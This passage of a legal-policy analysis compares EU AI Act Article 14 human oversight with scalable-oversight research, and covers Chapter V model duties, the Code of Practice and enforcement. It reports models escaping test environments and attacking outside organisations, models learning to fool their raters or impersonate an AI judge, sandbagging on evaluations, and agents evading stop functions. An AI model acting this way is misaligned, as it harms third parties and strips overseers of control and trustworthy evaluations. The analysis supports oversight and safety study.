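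However, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) identify a weak point in the exemptions in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The exemption for systems that detect patterns in past decisions relies on "proper human review", and providers decide for themselves whether it applies. If reviewers tend to accept whatever the system flags, this safeguard may not work, and Article 14 would not correct the problem because it does not apply to exempt systems.

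### Why awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement

Under Article 14(4)(b), overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they see several problems with how it does so.

A provider may treat the duty as one of giving notice. A line in the manual saying that users tend to rely too much on AI would make recruiters aware of the problem, at least when they read it, but awareness doesn't necessarily change behaviour. The generic AI's recommendations influenced the professionals in the Commission's experiment even though they had read a warning about it, although that warning was about discrimination rather than automation bias.

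Another problem is that the duty falls only on the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions. The deployer controls the overseer's workload, training and working environment. These all affect automation bias, which Article 26 doesn't mention. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty anyway, because the "competence, training and authority" that Article 26 requires make sense only in light of Article 14.

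Automation bias would also be hard to prove. One wrong decision doesn't show it, since the recruiter may have made an honest mistake. An authority would need many decisions, or an expert to check the records for signs such as approvals only seconds apart. The authority would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a provider who promises that the selection rate for any group will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool invites four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise. But the difference is one person, and a recruiter who lets the result stand may have judged it fair rather than trusted the tool too much.

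Finally, Article 14 names only one bias, automation bias. A provider worried about Article 14 might design the tool to make recruiters doubt it, and the recruiters might then reject correct outputs too often. This is a realistic danger, because the professionals in the Commission's study seldom followed good advice.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading the duty in light of the word "effectively", so that providers and deployers would have to take measures that actually reduce over-reliance. They also want the harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including other biases. This reading fits the article's purpose better than treating a line in the manual as enough, but a provider could still cite the weaker wording.

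### Four conditions for effective oversight

The four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight are a more useful way to find out what is wrong, because each can fail for different reasons. For a recruiter who oversees a CV-screening tool, they might look like this:

| Condition | What the recruiter needs | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A way to restore an applicant or pause the rejections that really works | An override that nobody acts on, or only seconds to react |
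| Knowledge | Enough understanding to notice a likely mistake and know what to do about it | Missing information, or a score that colours how she reads the CV |
| Self-control | The ability to stay attentive and carry out her decisions | Exhaustion, or work so dull that her mind wanders |
| Fitting intentions | A real wish to prevent harm | A conflicting target, such as inviting only the strongest candidates |

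A better stop button would not have helped the radiologists or the professionals in the Commission's experiment. The radiologists could already reject any suggestion, but by then it had influenced how they saw the image. The professionals also had full power to choose, but some of them had preferences and loyalties that didn't fit the role.

Sterz and colleagues suggest remedies for several of these problems. Overseers can train on cases where the system is wrong, or form their own opinion before they see its output. Making people think about a case first seems to reduce the output's influence somewhat, though they like the system less. Other measures can either improve or weaken oversight. An overseer who has to justify her decisions may pay more attention, but if she must file a report only when she overrides the system, she may let a doubtful output pass to avoid writing one.

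Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree. Like Article 14, they do not specify how effective it must be for a given use.

### Testing whether oversight works

The natural reply to Green is to test human oversight instead of assuming that it works. Langer and colleagues compare two ways to test it, checklists and empirical trials. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has had suitable training and been told about automation bias. In an empirical trial, overseers would work with the system for a set time while researchers recorded which faulty outputs they noticed and whether they intervened correctly. A trial could also compare two designs, such as two kinds of explanation, to see which helps more.

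A trial has to measure both how many mistakes people catch and how many correct decisions they overturn. Suppose testers mix 40 wrongly rejected applications with 360 correctly rejected ones, and a recruiter restores 30 of the 40. She has caught 75% of the mistakes, but the testers must also count how many of the other 360 she restores, since someone who restored every application would catch all 40 mistakes. With only 40 planted mistakes, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%. She may also be more alert during a test than in her everyday work.

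Such trials need people trained in psychology or similar fields, and it isn't clear how often a company should repeat them, such as after a software update or when a new recruiter takes over. There may also be no agreed right answer to test fairness against. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, using a trial when a checklist gives no clear result. They also warn that without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

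The researchers in The Parliament Magazine want the Act to make tests of human oversight mandatory. The Act doesn't explicitly require them now, but a provider who claims that human oversight reduces a risk would have trouble showing this in the tests that Article 9 requires without some trial of the people involved. It would be reasonable to use a checklist for every system and add a trial for those where an unnoticed mistake could do serious harm.

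### When the system is an agent

All the experiments above involved separate outputs that a person could check one by one, but an AI agent may take dozens of actions an hour, each depending on the one before. A hiring agent, for example, could search for candidates, write to them, answer their questions and arrange interviews. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, as quoted by the compliance company Enzai, agents that act together are high-risk if their linked actions jointly serve a high-risk purpose. A company therefore can't avoid Article 14 by dividing the hiring process among several agents.

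*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises Article 14(4) for assuming that overseers can understand a system's behaviour in real time and that somebody can stop or reverse its actions. Both assumptions may be false for agents. A recruiter can pause a hiring agent, but she can't unsend a message that a candidate has already read.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that having a person approve each action would satisfy the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. Someone who approves 60 actions an hour has one minute per action and a strong incentive to stop reading them. Nannini and colleagues think the right kind of oversight has to depend on the action, and that no existing infrastructure for controlling agents at runtime adequately adapts oversight in this way. One proposal is for software to estimate the risk of each action and the uncertainty of that estimate, then permit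 the action, block it or send it to a person. *Article 14 at runtime*, a forum post by the promoter of such a tool, compares this to banks, which score every transaction but show staff only a few. The comparison is helpful, but the post offers no evidence that overseers do better with the tool.

Baum and colleagues use the term "anticipatory oversight" for deciding in advance how an agent should behave. Their example is an agent that manages the correspondence of a research group's leader. The agent declines meetings when her diary is full, and each refusal is sensible. Over a week, however, most of the refusals go to students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The group leader would object to this pattern, but she couldn't have seen it in any single refusal. Such an agent would probably not be high-risk under the Act, but the problem is the same for systems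 that are.

Under the proposal, she would first write what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content:

- the purposes the agent should pursue, and which come first if they conflict
- the limits on what it may do, such as which documents it may share
- the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, such as her duty to supervise students
- the conditions under which it must hand a decision to her

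After the agent has worked for a while, she compares its record with the agenda, notices what she left out and revises it. She can still intervene while the agent is working.

Baum and colleagues match their framework to most of the abilities in Article 14(4), including interpreting outputs and stopping the system, but not to point (b), on automation bias. Automation bias could easily return when the group leader reads the agent's own justifications at the end of a busy week and finds them all reasonable.

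Baum and colleagues accept that companies could turn agendas and inspections into "oversight theatre", with impressive documents that change nothing. The method also takes time and attention that many employers may not provide. A deployer who writes a detailed agenda might conceivably modify the system so much that the deployer legally becomes a provider. The proposal is a philosophical account, and no trial has yet shown whether ordinary managers can write agendas that anticipate the important cases. Baum and colleagues also think current agents probably don't meet the proposal's technical conditions.

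### Assistance and replacement

If an overseer can't judge the output or keep pace with the system, another AI system might help her. Article 14 mentions tools for the interface and for interpreting output, and it doesn't exclude tools that use AI. But the overseers must be natural persons, and they must themselves be able to understand the system, make decisions and intervene.

It follows that AI may assist the overseer but may not take her place. Whether a tool does one or the other depends on what it leaves her to do. For the CV-screening tool, with 2,700 rejected applicants, the line might run like this:

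| AI tool | What the recruiter does | Likely status under Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| A critic points out a line in the CV that the screening tool overlooked | Reads the line and decides | Assistance |
| A summary condenses a long application and links to the original passages | Checks the important passages and decides | Assistance, if she has time to open them |
| A monitor picks 50 rejections for review | Judges those 50 | Assistance, if she can also open the others and somebody checks the monitor |
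| A second AI system confirms or reverses every rejection | Nothing | Replacement |

The last column is an interpretation, since the article doesn't mention AI assistants and no court has ruled on them. A system of the last kind wouldn't count as human oversight, but it could reduce wrong rejections and so help the provider meet the requirements on risk management and accuracy. An AI system also couldn't be one of the two verifiers that Article 14(5) requires for biometric identification, because both must be natural persons. If both people relied on the same AI summary of a match, it would be doubtful whether they had verified it "separately".

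Monitors are the hardest case because they filter what the overseer sees. Sterz and colleagues think such preselection can help, for instance by setting aside applicants whom the system has obviously treated fairly. The risk is errors of omission, a form of automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes these errors, where people fail to act because the AI didn't prompt them, from errors of commission, where they follow wrong advice. A recruiter who reads only what the monitor flags will make an error of omission whenever the monitor misses a problem.

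She can guard against this by also reading a random sample of the cases that the monitor did not flag. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if she reads 100 cases and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or some 80 wrongly rejected people among the remaining applications.

AI assistance may also make people worse at oversight over time. *The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 opinion article from the World Economic Forum, argues that people keep their judgement through practice, and that AI is taking over that practice. A lawyer who only reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years may become worse at noticing what is missing from one. The article recommends regularly working without the system, as pilots regularly fly without the autopilot. It relies more on argument than measurement, but the 2024 meta-analysis gives a reason to take it seriously,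 since people added most where they were better at the task than the AI.

### What carries over from research on AI-assisted judges

Some findings from tests of critics and debates should apply to overseers. Like the judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a recruiter will probably benefit only from a critic that is better than she is at spotting mistakes, and only if she checks its objections. She can check an objection like "see page 2, forklift certificate" in seconds, but she would mostly have to take "this rejection seems unfair" on trust. A single critique also brought nearly all the benefit of a longer debate, which is useful because few overseers have time to read several rounds.

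Results for AI judges are a poor guide to what a human overseer will do. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate helped people but did not reliably help AI judges. Only the results with people bear directly on Article 14, but those participants worked for a short time on questions set by someone else. They didn't have to stay attentive for months or explain delays to a manager.

Mistakes are also much rarer in most real work than in experiments. When Khan and colleagues tested a single AI adviser, it argued for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose instead that 27 of the 2,700 rejections are wrong, and that a critic objects to 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. It will raise about 24 justified objections and 267 unjustified ones. Because more than nine in ten objections are unjustified, the recruiter may well stop reading them carefully before she reaches the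 justified ones. A critic that does very well in an experiment where half the answers are wrong can therefore be of little use in a workplace, so a provider should test it with a realistic share of mistakes.

In other respects, overseers have an easier task than raters. They can telephone an applicant, ask for a missing document or postpone the decision, while the judges in debate experiments usually had to choose between two answers. The critic's parameters also normally stay fixed while recruiters use it, so it cannot learn what they will accept. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' training experiment did learn this about its judge. A fixed critic may still have learned persuasive habits during training, and if the provider later retrains it to produce objections that recruiters accept, the original problem returns.

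## What does EU law require of those who train general-purpose models?

A company that trains a general-purpose AI model must document how it did so. If the model is among the most capable, the company must also test it, reduce the large-scale risks it poses, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties are in Articles 53 and 55, in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models (Chapter V). Article 14 is in the chapter on high-risk systems (Chapter III) and does not apply to models as such. Chapter V doesn't prescribe a method for training a model on tasks whose results people cannot judge.

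The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025. The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not these. According to the European Commission, the Chapter V duties apply to every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including providers from outside the EU. In the loan example, they apply to the company that provides the language model, even if it is American, but normally not to the bank or the maker of the scoring product.

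### Documenting the training

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties under the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request
- give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act themselves
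- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters do not have to document the model or give information about it to other companies, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Chapter V supports human oversight mainly by requiring model providers to give information to the companies that build on their models. The maker of a CV-screening tool can warn recruiters that the model misreads foreign certificates only if it knows about the problem, and Article 53 entitles it to some of this information without negotiation.

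*Annex XI* of the Act, reproduced by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. Providers must describe their training methods, the key design choices, "the rationale and assumptions made", and what the model "is designed to optimise for". They must also describe the training data and how they obtained and selected it.

In the loan example, the company would have to record that it rewarded the answers its raters preferred. Arguably, it should also record its assumption that raters can recognise a good financial analysis in fifteen minutes, because the choice of reward depends on that assumption. An official who asked for the file could then see that the training signal was doubtful. But the annex is about documentation, so a company can comply by accurately describing a poor method.

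For models with systemic risk, the annex also requires developers to describe in detail, "where applicable", their measures for adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and for "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". The Act thus mentions alignment as something developers do to a model, but it doesn't define the word or set a standard for how well they must do it.

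### Extra duties for the most capable models

The Act defines systemic risk narrowly. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its number of users and its access to tools.

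The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out what providers of such models must do in addition:

- evaluate the model using protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, "including their sources"
- record and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures
- adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

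The duty to mitigate risks comes closest to regulating the training signal, because it covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. If a company's rewards train a model to deceive its raters, and this could lead to harm on a large enough scale, those rewards are a source of systemic risk and the company has to mitigate that risk.

However, many consequences of poor ratings will not reach that threshold. Suppose fifty banks use the language model in the loan example, and it often overlooks debts. The mistake spreads widely, but a much weaker model could make it too, so the risk is hard to call specific to the most advanced capabilities. Chapter V would probably not require the company to correct the mistake, though the banks' scoring systems would still have to be accurate enough under Article 15.

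Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory text, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that international approaches have identified. It also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. The recital creates no duty, but it makes it difficult for a provider to argue that loss of control is too speculative to count as a systemic risk.

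### What the Code of Practice asks

Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which came out on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as voluntary and lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

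The duties in Articles 53 and 55 bind companies whether or not they sign the Code. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. A company that signs gets more legal certainty, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a process that signatories must complete at least once before they place a model on the market:

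1. Identify the systemic risks that could stem from the model.
2. Analyse each one, by evaluating the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and repeat the process.

Signatories must also run lighter evaluations at set points throughout the model's life. They can define these points by the amount of computation used in training, so that some evaluations happen before training ends.

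Four risks are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or switch off a model. Possible causes include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, and a model's resistance to changes in its goals. Signatories must define measurable levels for each of the four risks, including at least one level that the model has not reached.

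A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. In principle, this requirement could stop a training run. But companies set their own criteria for what is acceptable, and although they must justify these criteria to the AI Office, they have considerable freedom to make them lenient.

The chapter then requires safeguards that are "appropriate", including being robust enough against people who try to get around them. It gives eight kinds of example. Two of them involve training:

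- filtering the training data, for instance to remove material that might make a model's written reasoning an unreliable guide to how it reached its answer
- changing the model's behaviour, for instance by fine-tuning it to refuse certain requests

Most of the other measures on the list work outside the model, for example by filtering its outputs or giving access only to vetted users. The list is open-ended and includes emerging methods, such as defences against a model that can subvert its other safeguards. Debate, AI critics and weak-to-strong generalisation are not on it, but a company could use any of them.

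Training also comes up in the report that a signatory must give the AI Office about each model, normally by the time it places the model on the market. This Model Report has to cover, among other things:

- how the company developed the model, including the training method and data, and how these differ from those of its other models
- how the company wants the model to behave, including which principles take priority
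- how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models"
- the limitations of each safeguard
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models

The chapter's example of a limitation is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour might make later bad behaviour harder to identify. Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval had a similar effect. A signatory that sees this happen has to report it. But the public may never learn of it, because companies publish only a summary of the report, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

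### Four meanings of "oversight" in the Code

The phrase "scalable oversight" does not occur anywhere in the safety and security chapter. The word "oversight" occurs eight times, in four senses:

| Where it occurs | Times | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| The list of dangerous capabilities, and the definitions of deception and of a valid evaluation | 4 | Checks on a model that the model might evade or undermine |
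| The list of other sources of risk | 1 | How much control people have over a model, "e.g. degree of model autonomy" |
| The rules on responsibilities within the company | 2 | Supervision of the company's risk management by a board committee or an independent body |
| The contents of the Model Report | 1 | The use of one model to check others |

The entry on model autonomy is the closest to human oversight in Article 14. Under this entry, a signatory looking for risks considers how the level of human control may raise or lower them. The signatory does not have to give any particular person the ability to override an output.

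The Model Report entry comes closest to scalable oversight. Suppose a company uses an older model to rate a newer one's answers during training. If the Code covers the older model, its report must describe this use, and the newer model's report must describe the training method. The AI Office could then ask whether the newer model had learned to fool the older one, as happened in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. The Code requires the company to disclose its use of AI raters, but doesn't require it to use them or to pair them with a critic.

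The board committee is further from both, since its members oversee the company's procedures for managing risk and may never see any of the model's outputs.

### What a duty without a prescribed method means

A provider that must reduce a risk but may choose how can often comply without improving the training signal. Suppose a signatory finds halfway through training that its model has started to impersonate the AI judge that rates its answers. The signatory has to consider whether this is a form of deception that contributes to loss of control. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it could use a scalable oversight method and have a critic check each answer before the judge rewards it. It could also replace the judge with paid experts, monitor the finished model's outputs, restrict who can use it, or abandon the model, none of which is scalable oversight.

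This freedom is limited to measures that work. Signatories must evaluate their safeguards and take into account how far these have already been circumvented or disabled. If the model also learned to evade the output monitor, the company could not rely on that monitor to make the risk acceptable. As under Article 14, changing the training might then be the only option left.

The "state of the art" requirement limits the choice further, though it is stricter for testing than for training. In Article 55 it applies only to the protocols and tools for evaluating a model. Samwald and colleagues also apply it to risk modelling and the company's overall safety framework. Safeguards must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether or not they are state of the art. But according to an introductory passage, appropriate measures will often have to be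 at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

The glossary also distinguishes the state of the art from best practice, which is whatever providers of such models accept as working best at the time. The state of the art goes beyond this and is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", so a method can be state of the art before any company uses it in production. One could argue from this that a signatory worried about deceptive models should already be training them with critics or debate.

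This argument is weak for now, because a measure still has to be suitable for the risk, and Kenton and colleagues did not test whether debate makes a model easier to control. If later research showed that it did, a signatory that trained on unaided ratings would find its choice much harder to defend, since it must be able to explain to the AI Office why it relies on the measures it chose.

Scalable oversight may have more influence through the rules on evaluation. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. They must also make the results as accurate as is scientifically possible in the test setting. If evaluators can't tell whether a model's long technical answer would help an attacker, they have the same problem as the raters in the loan example. An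 AI critic would help them by pointing out the answer's flaws, and the Code gives companies a stronger reason to develop such a critic for evaluation than for training.

Another recent change to the Act also mentions training as one option and leaves the choice to the provider. The Digital Omnibus bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban includes systems for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not taken adequate safety measures. Recital 12 of the European Union's official text lists data cleaning and "refusal training" as possible measures, along with usage restrictions and content filters. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It concerns AI systems and is not part of the duties in Chapter V.

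### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could do little if a company ignored its duties under Chapter V. The Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only in August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office, whereas national authorities will be the main enforcers of Article 14.

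The AI Office is small for the task. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). It also faces political pressure, because many of the companies concerned are American. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026).

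The first test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in October that the requests concerned "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

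The Commission also consulted its panel of independent scientists. The Commission's *AI scientific panel* page records a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. As of 6 December, the investigations were still only a reported plan. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

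### Does the Act cover research before release?

The main legal obstacle to these investigations is that the Act largely exempts research. Article 2, in the text from Osborne Clarke, contains two exemptions:

- Paragraph 6 exempts AI systems and models that someone has developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Paragraph 8 exempts any research, testing or development activity before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. This does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

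The first exemption will rarely help a company that plans to sell its model. The exemption for activity before release matters much more, because most training happens then. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

The Act still reaches training despite this exemption. Once a company places a model on the market, it needs documentation of how it trained the model, and it must have dealt with systemic risks that stem from development. It can't refuse to describe the rewards it used in training on the ground that it chose them before release. But the exemption makes it doubtful whether the Commission can act on something that happens during testing, such as a model escaping, or on a model that the company never releases.

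*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) focuses on whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Some lawyers think it does not, because both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested avoiding this problem by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. Article 55 gives this argument some support because it explicitly mentions risks from development. But the duty to assess such risks applies only to models the Act covers, so the argument doesn't solve the problem for a model that was not yet on the market.

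The Commission would be in a stronger position if the models involved had already been released. The exemption covers only activity "prior to" a model's release, so it would be hard to apply to later tests of the same model. The company could still dispute whether it was the same model, for example if it had removed the safeguards for the test. The Code treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model, which would help the Commission.

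It could also argue that the agents were in real-world conditions once they reached outside organisations. This argument is less convincing because the Act provides for companies to plan real-world tests, with objectives, a method and a defined group of people, and an accidental escape is not a test of that kind.

Both companies have signed the Code, which commits them to managing risk during development as well as after release. This makes it awkward for them to argue that their internal testing is outside the Commission's authority. Legally, however, the Code is a way to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55, and it cannot extend the Act to activities that Article 2 exempts.

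A company may also keep a model for itself, perhaps to rate the answers of other models in training. The European Commission, relying on recital 97, explains in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Models used for purely internal processes are exempt, unless they carry systemic risk. A powerful model that a company uses only internally could therefore fall under Chapter V.

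The company could reply that a model it uses only for research isn't a general-purpose model under the Act's definition. It could also point out that a system is put into service for a company's own use only if that use is "in the Union". A model that runs only on servers in California and rates answers only for staff there would then probably remain outside the Act, even if it determined how the company's European products behave. The Act would still cover those products, and their documentation would have to describe the training method.

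## What goes wrong when the two meanings are treated as one?

Treating human oversight and scalable oversight as the same thing can lead to wrong conclusions about what the law requires, what a test proves and who has to pay. Few researchers fully equate the two in print. Papers on scalable oversight usually justify it by the difficulty of judging capable models, and few, if any, seem to give Article 14 as the reason for the research. More often, a text mentions the two ideas close together without explaining the difference.

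*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites the Act's requirement for effective human oversight and correctly describes it in terms of monitoring, intervening and overriding. It then calls "human-in-the-loop" a common approach to human oversight and defines the phrase to include labelling data. A reader could easily conclude that a company meets the Act's requirement by paying people to rate a model's answers.

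In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) applies the research term to systems in use. Kolt argues that people cannot monitor AI agents well enough alone, because agents work very fast and often do things that are hard to evaluate. Kolt considers using other AI agents as monitors promising but "potentially perilous", since they can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch. Kolt calls the effort to develop such monitors "scalable oversight" and cites, among other papers, the original study of weak-to-strong generalisation and the 2024 debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues. Neither study tested a monitor on working agents. Kolt does keep this research distinct from the law, noting in separate footnotes that Article 14 requires human oversight "in certain contexts" and that Article 72 requires monitoring, without claiming that AI monitors would satisfy either article.

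In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) discuss a different confusion, between oversight and control. They define control as operational measures, taken before or during use, that prevent failures. Oversight means reviewing what has happened or setting policy, to detect failures, correct them and discourage new ones. They worry that the AI Act and similar texts will turn vague or inconsistent meanings into legal requirements.

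Manheim and Homewood's definitions don't match the Act's. In their terms, a recruiter who stops a rejection email before it goes out is exercising control, and one who reviews last week's rejections is exercising oversight, but Article 14 can cover both. They also class RLHF as a form of control, so their work doesn't support the idea that a law on oversight must cover training. After criticising the Act for not defining its oversight requirements clearly, they make the small mistake of writing that these are "evidently left for the Code of Practice". The Code is about general-purpose models, and the details of Article 14 are left to the standards bodies, which they mention in their next sentence.

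### "The Act already requires scalable oversight"

The usual argument for this claim is that the Act requires effective oversight of AI, that people cannot effectively oversee very capable AI without scalable oversight, and that the Act therefore requires scalable oversight. Each premise is true in some sense, but "oversight" means something different in each. In the first it refers to people watching over high-risk systems in use, and in the second mainly to people judging a model's answers in training. The obligations in Article 14 do not apply to AI models, as In Principle stresses.

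Loose paraphrases of Article 14 make the reasoning look better than it is. According to *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), Article 14 requires "AI systems" to operate under meaningful human control and requires that "ultimate responsibility remains with human operators". The paper's title shows that it is about high-risk systems, but someone who quotes the sentence without the title would extend the duty to every chatbot. The part about responsibility also misstates Article 14, which sets requirements for a product's design and does not assign blame when something goes wrong.

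The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible, and it separately requires providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks. Neither duty specifies how to supervise a model in training.

### "People can override it, so the model is aligned"

Suppose two CV-screening tools have the same pause button, and it works equally well in both. One tool uses a model that ranks applicants sensibly, and the other uses a model that has learned to write convincing reasons for bad rankings. The button lets a recruiter act on a mistake she notices, but it isn't evidence of how many mistakes there are or whether she would notice them. Her record of overrides doesn't settle this either, because if she has reversed none of 2,700 rejections, the model may be very good or its mistakes may be very hard to see.

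The Act separates stopping a system from correcting it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes the stop-button rule in Article 14(4)(e) alongside Article 20(1), which requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The employer's overseer must be able to stop the tool, but repairing it is the provider's responsibility.

Even the stop function of an AI agent may depend on the model's cooperation. Nannini and colleagues describe how training can lead an agent to evade oversight, so such a stop function may fail. A provider can avoid this by building a stop function outside the model, such as one that cuts off the agent's access to email. This makes the system safer, but it isn't evidence that the model is aligned, because it works whatever the model has learned to do.

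A similar mistake arises when people mention the Act's rule together with an AI developer's argument that its models could not scheme without getting caught. That argument depends on whether the developer's monitoring would detect a model pursuing hidden goals, while the Act's rule is about whether staff at a bank or an employer can step in. The developer could be right about its monitoring even if a bank using its model gave loan officers no way to reject a score.

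### "Debate made the judges more accurate, so the system complies"

Khan and colleagues found that debate made human judges much more accurate at answering questions about a story. This result is weak evidence that a credit-scoring product complies with Article 14, though a company selling one might cite it for that purpose. The judges were not loan officers, did not use the company's product, and had no applications to approve or stop.

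Some results in scalable oversight research involve no human judges. In the games that Engels and colleagues studied, the overseers were language models. Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons, so a high score in such a game cannot show that a system complies with it, though the score may help a developer choose a training method.

The company could build debate into its product, for instance by giving loan officers two opposing AI assessments of each application. It could then run the kind of trial Langer and colleagues describe. If loan officers caught more wrong scores with the two assessments than without them, that would be good evidence of compliance with part of Article 14. The company would still have to show that loan officers could reject a score and stop the system.

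*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly argues that a well-structured record produced by an AI agent can be an "evidence input" for Article 14, but that keeping the record does not fulfil the duty. The same is true of a stored debate transcript, which shows which arguments were available to the loan officer, but not whether she read them or had the authority to act on them.

### "The law demands the impossible"

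Research on scalable oversight starts from the fact that people cannot reliably judge the output of very capable models. Some people infer from this that nobody can comply with Article 14, because they take it to require reliable judgment. In Principle reports that critics of AI regulation regularly raise this doubt.

Wojdyło gives two answers in that analysis. The first is that EU lawmakers knew about the doubt but chose to keep people in charge as a matter of values. The second is that only people can understand the wider context in which a system operates and recognise the risks it poses, even where its abilities exceed theirs. The first explains the law but doesn't show that anyone can comply with it. The second is a factual claim that may become less true as AI improves.

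The wording of Article 14 provides a better answer. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) says the article "requires that a human be able to override". An overseer needs to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and recognise signs of trouble, but she doesn't have to be able to produce the output herself. The loan officer in the first example could not have calculated a credit score, but she could see that all the late payments fell within a stay in hospital, which was enough to reject the score.

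People can influence a system's outputs even when they can't judge each one in time. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. Nobody can intervene in time, but a person may be able to set how sensitive the brakes are beforehand and adjust the setting later based on experience. Whether this would be enough under Article 14 depends on the system and its risks.

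*Regulating AI Agents* makes a more careful version of the objection, limited to AI agents. It describes the control that Article 14(4) assumes as "difficult to establish" in practice, which is a serious criticism but weaker than calling it "impossible".

*Keeping an Eye on AI* accepts that human oversight may sometimes be impossible, and warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. If no design allows people to oversee a particular high-risk system effectively, the provider cannot lawfully sell it for that use once Article 14 applies. That may be a heavy burden, and critics can reasonably argue that it would keep useful products off the market. But the law does not require anything impossible, because a provider can always comply by not selling the product.

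### "The duty already applies"

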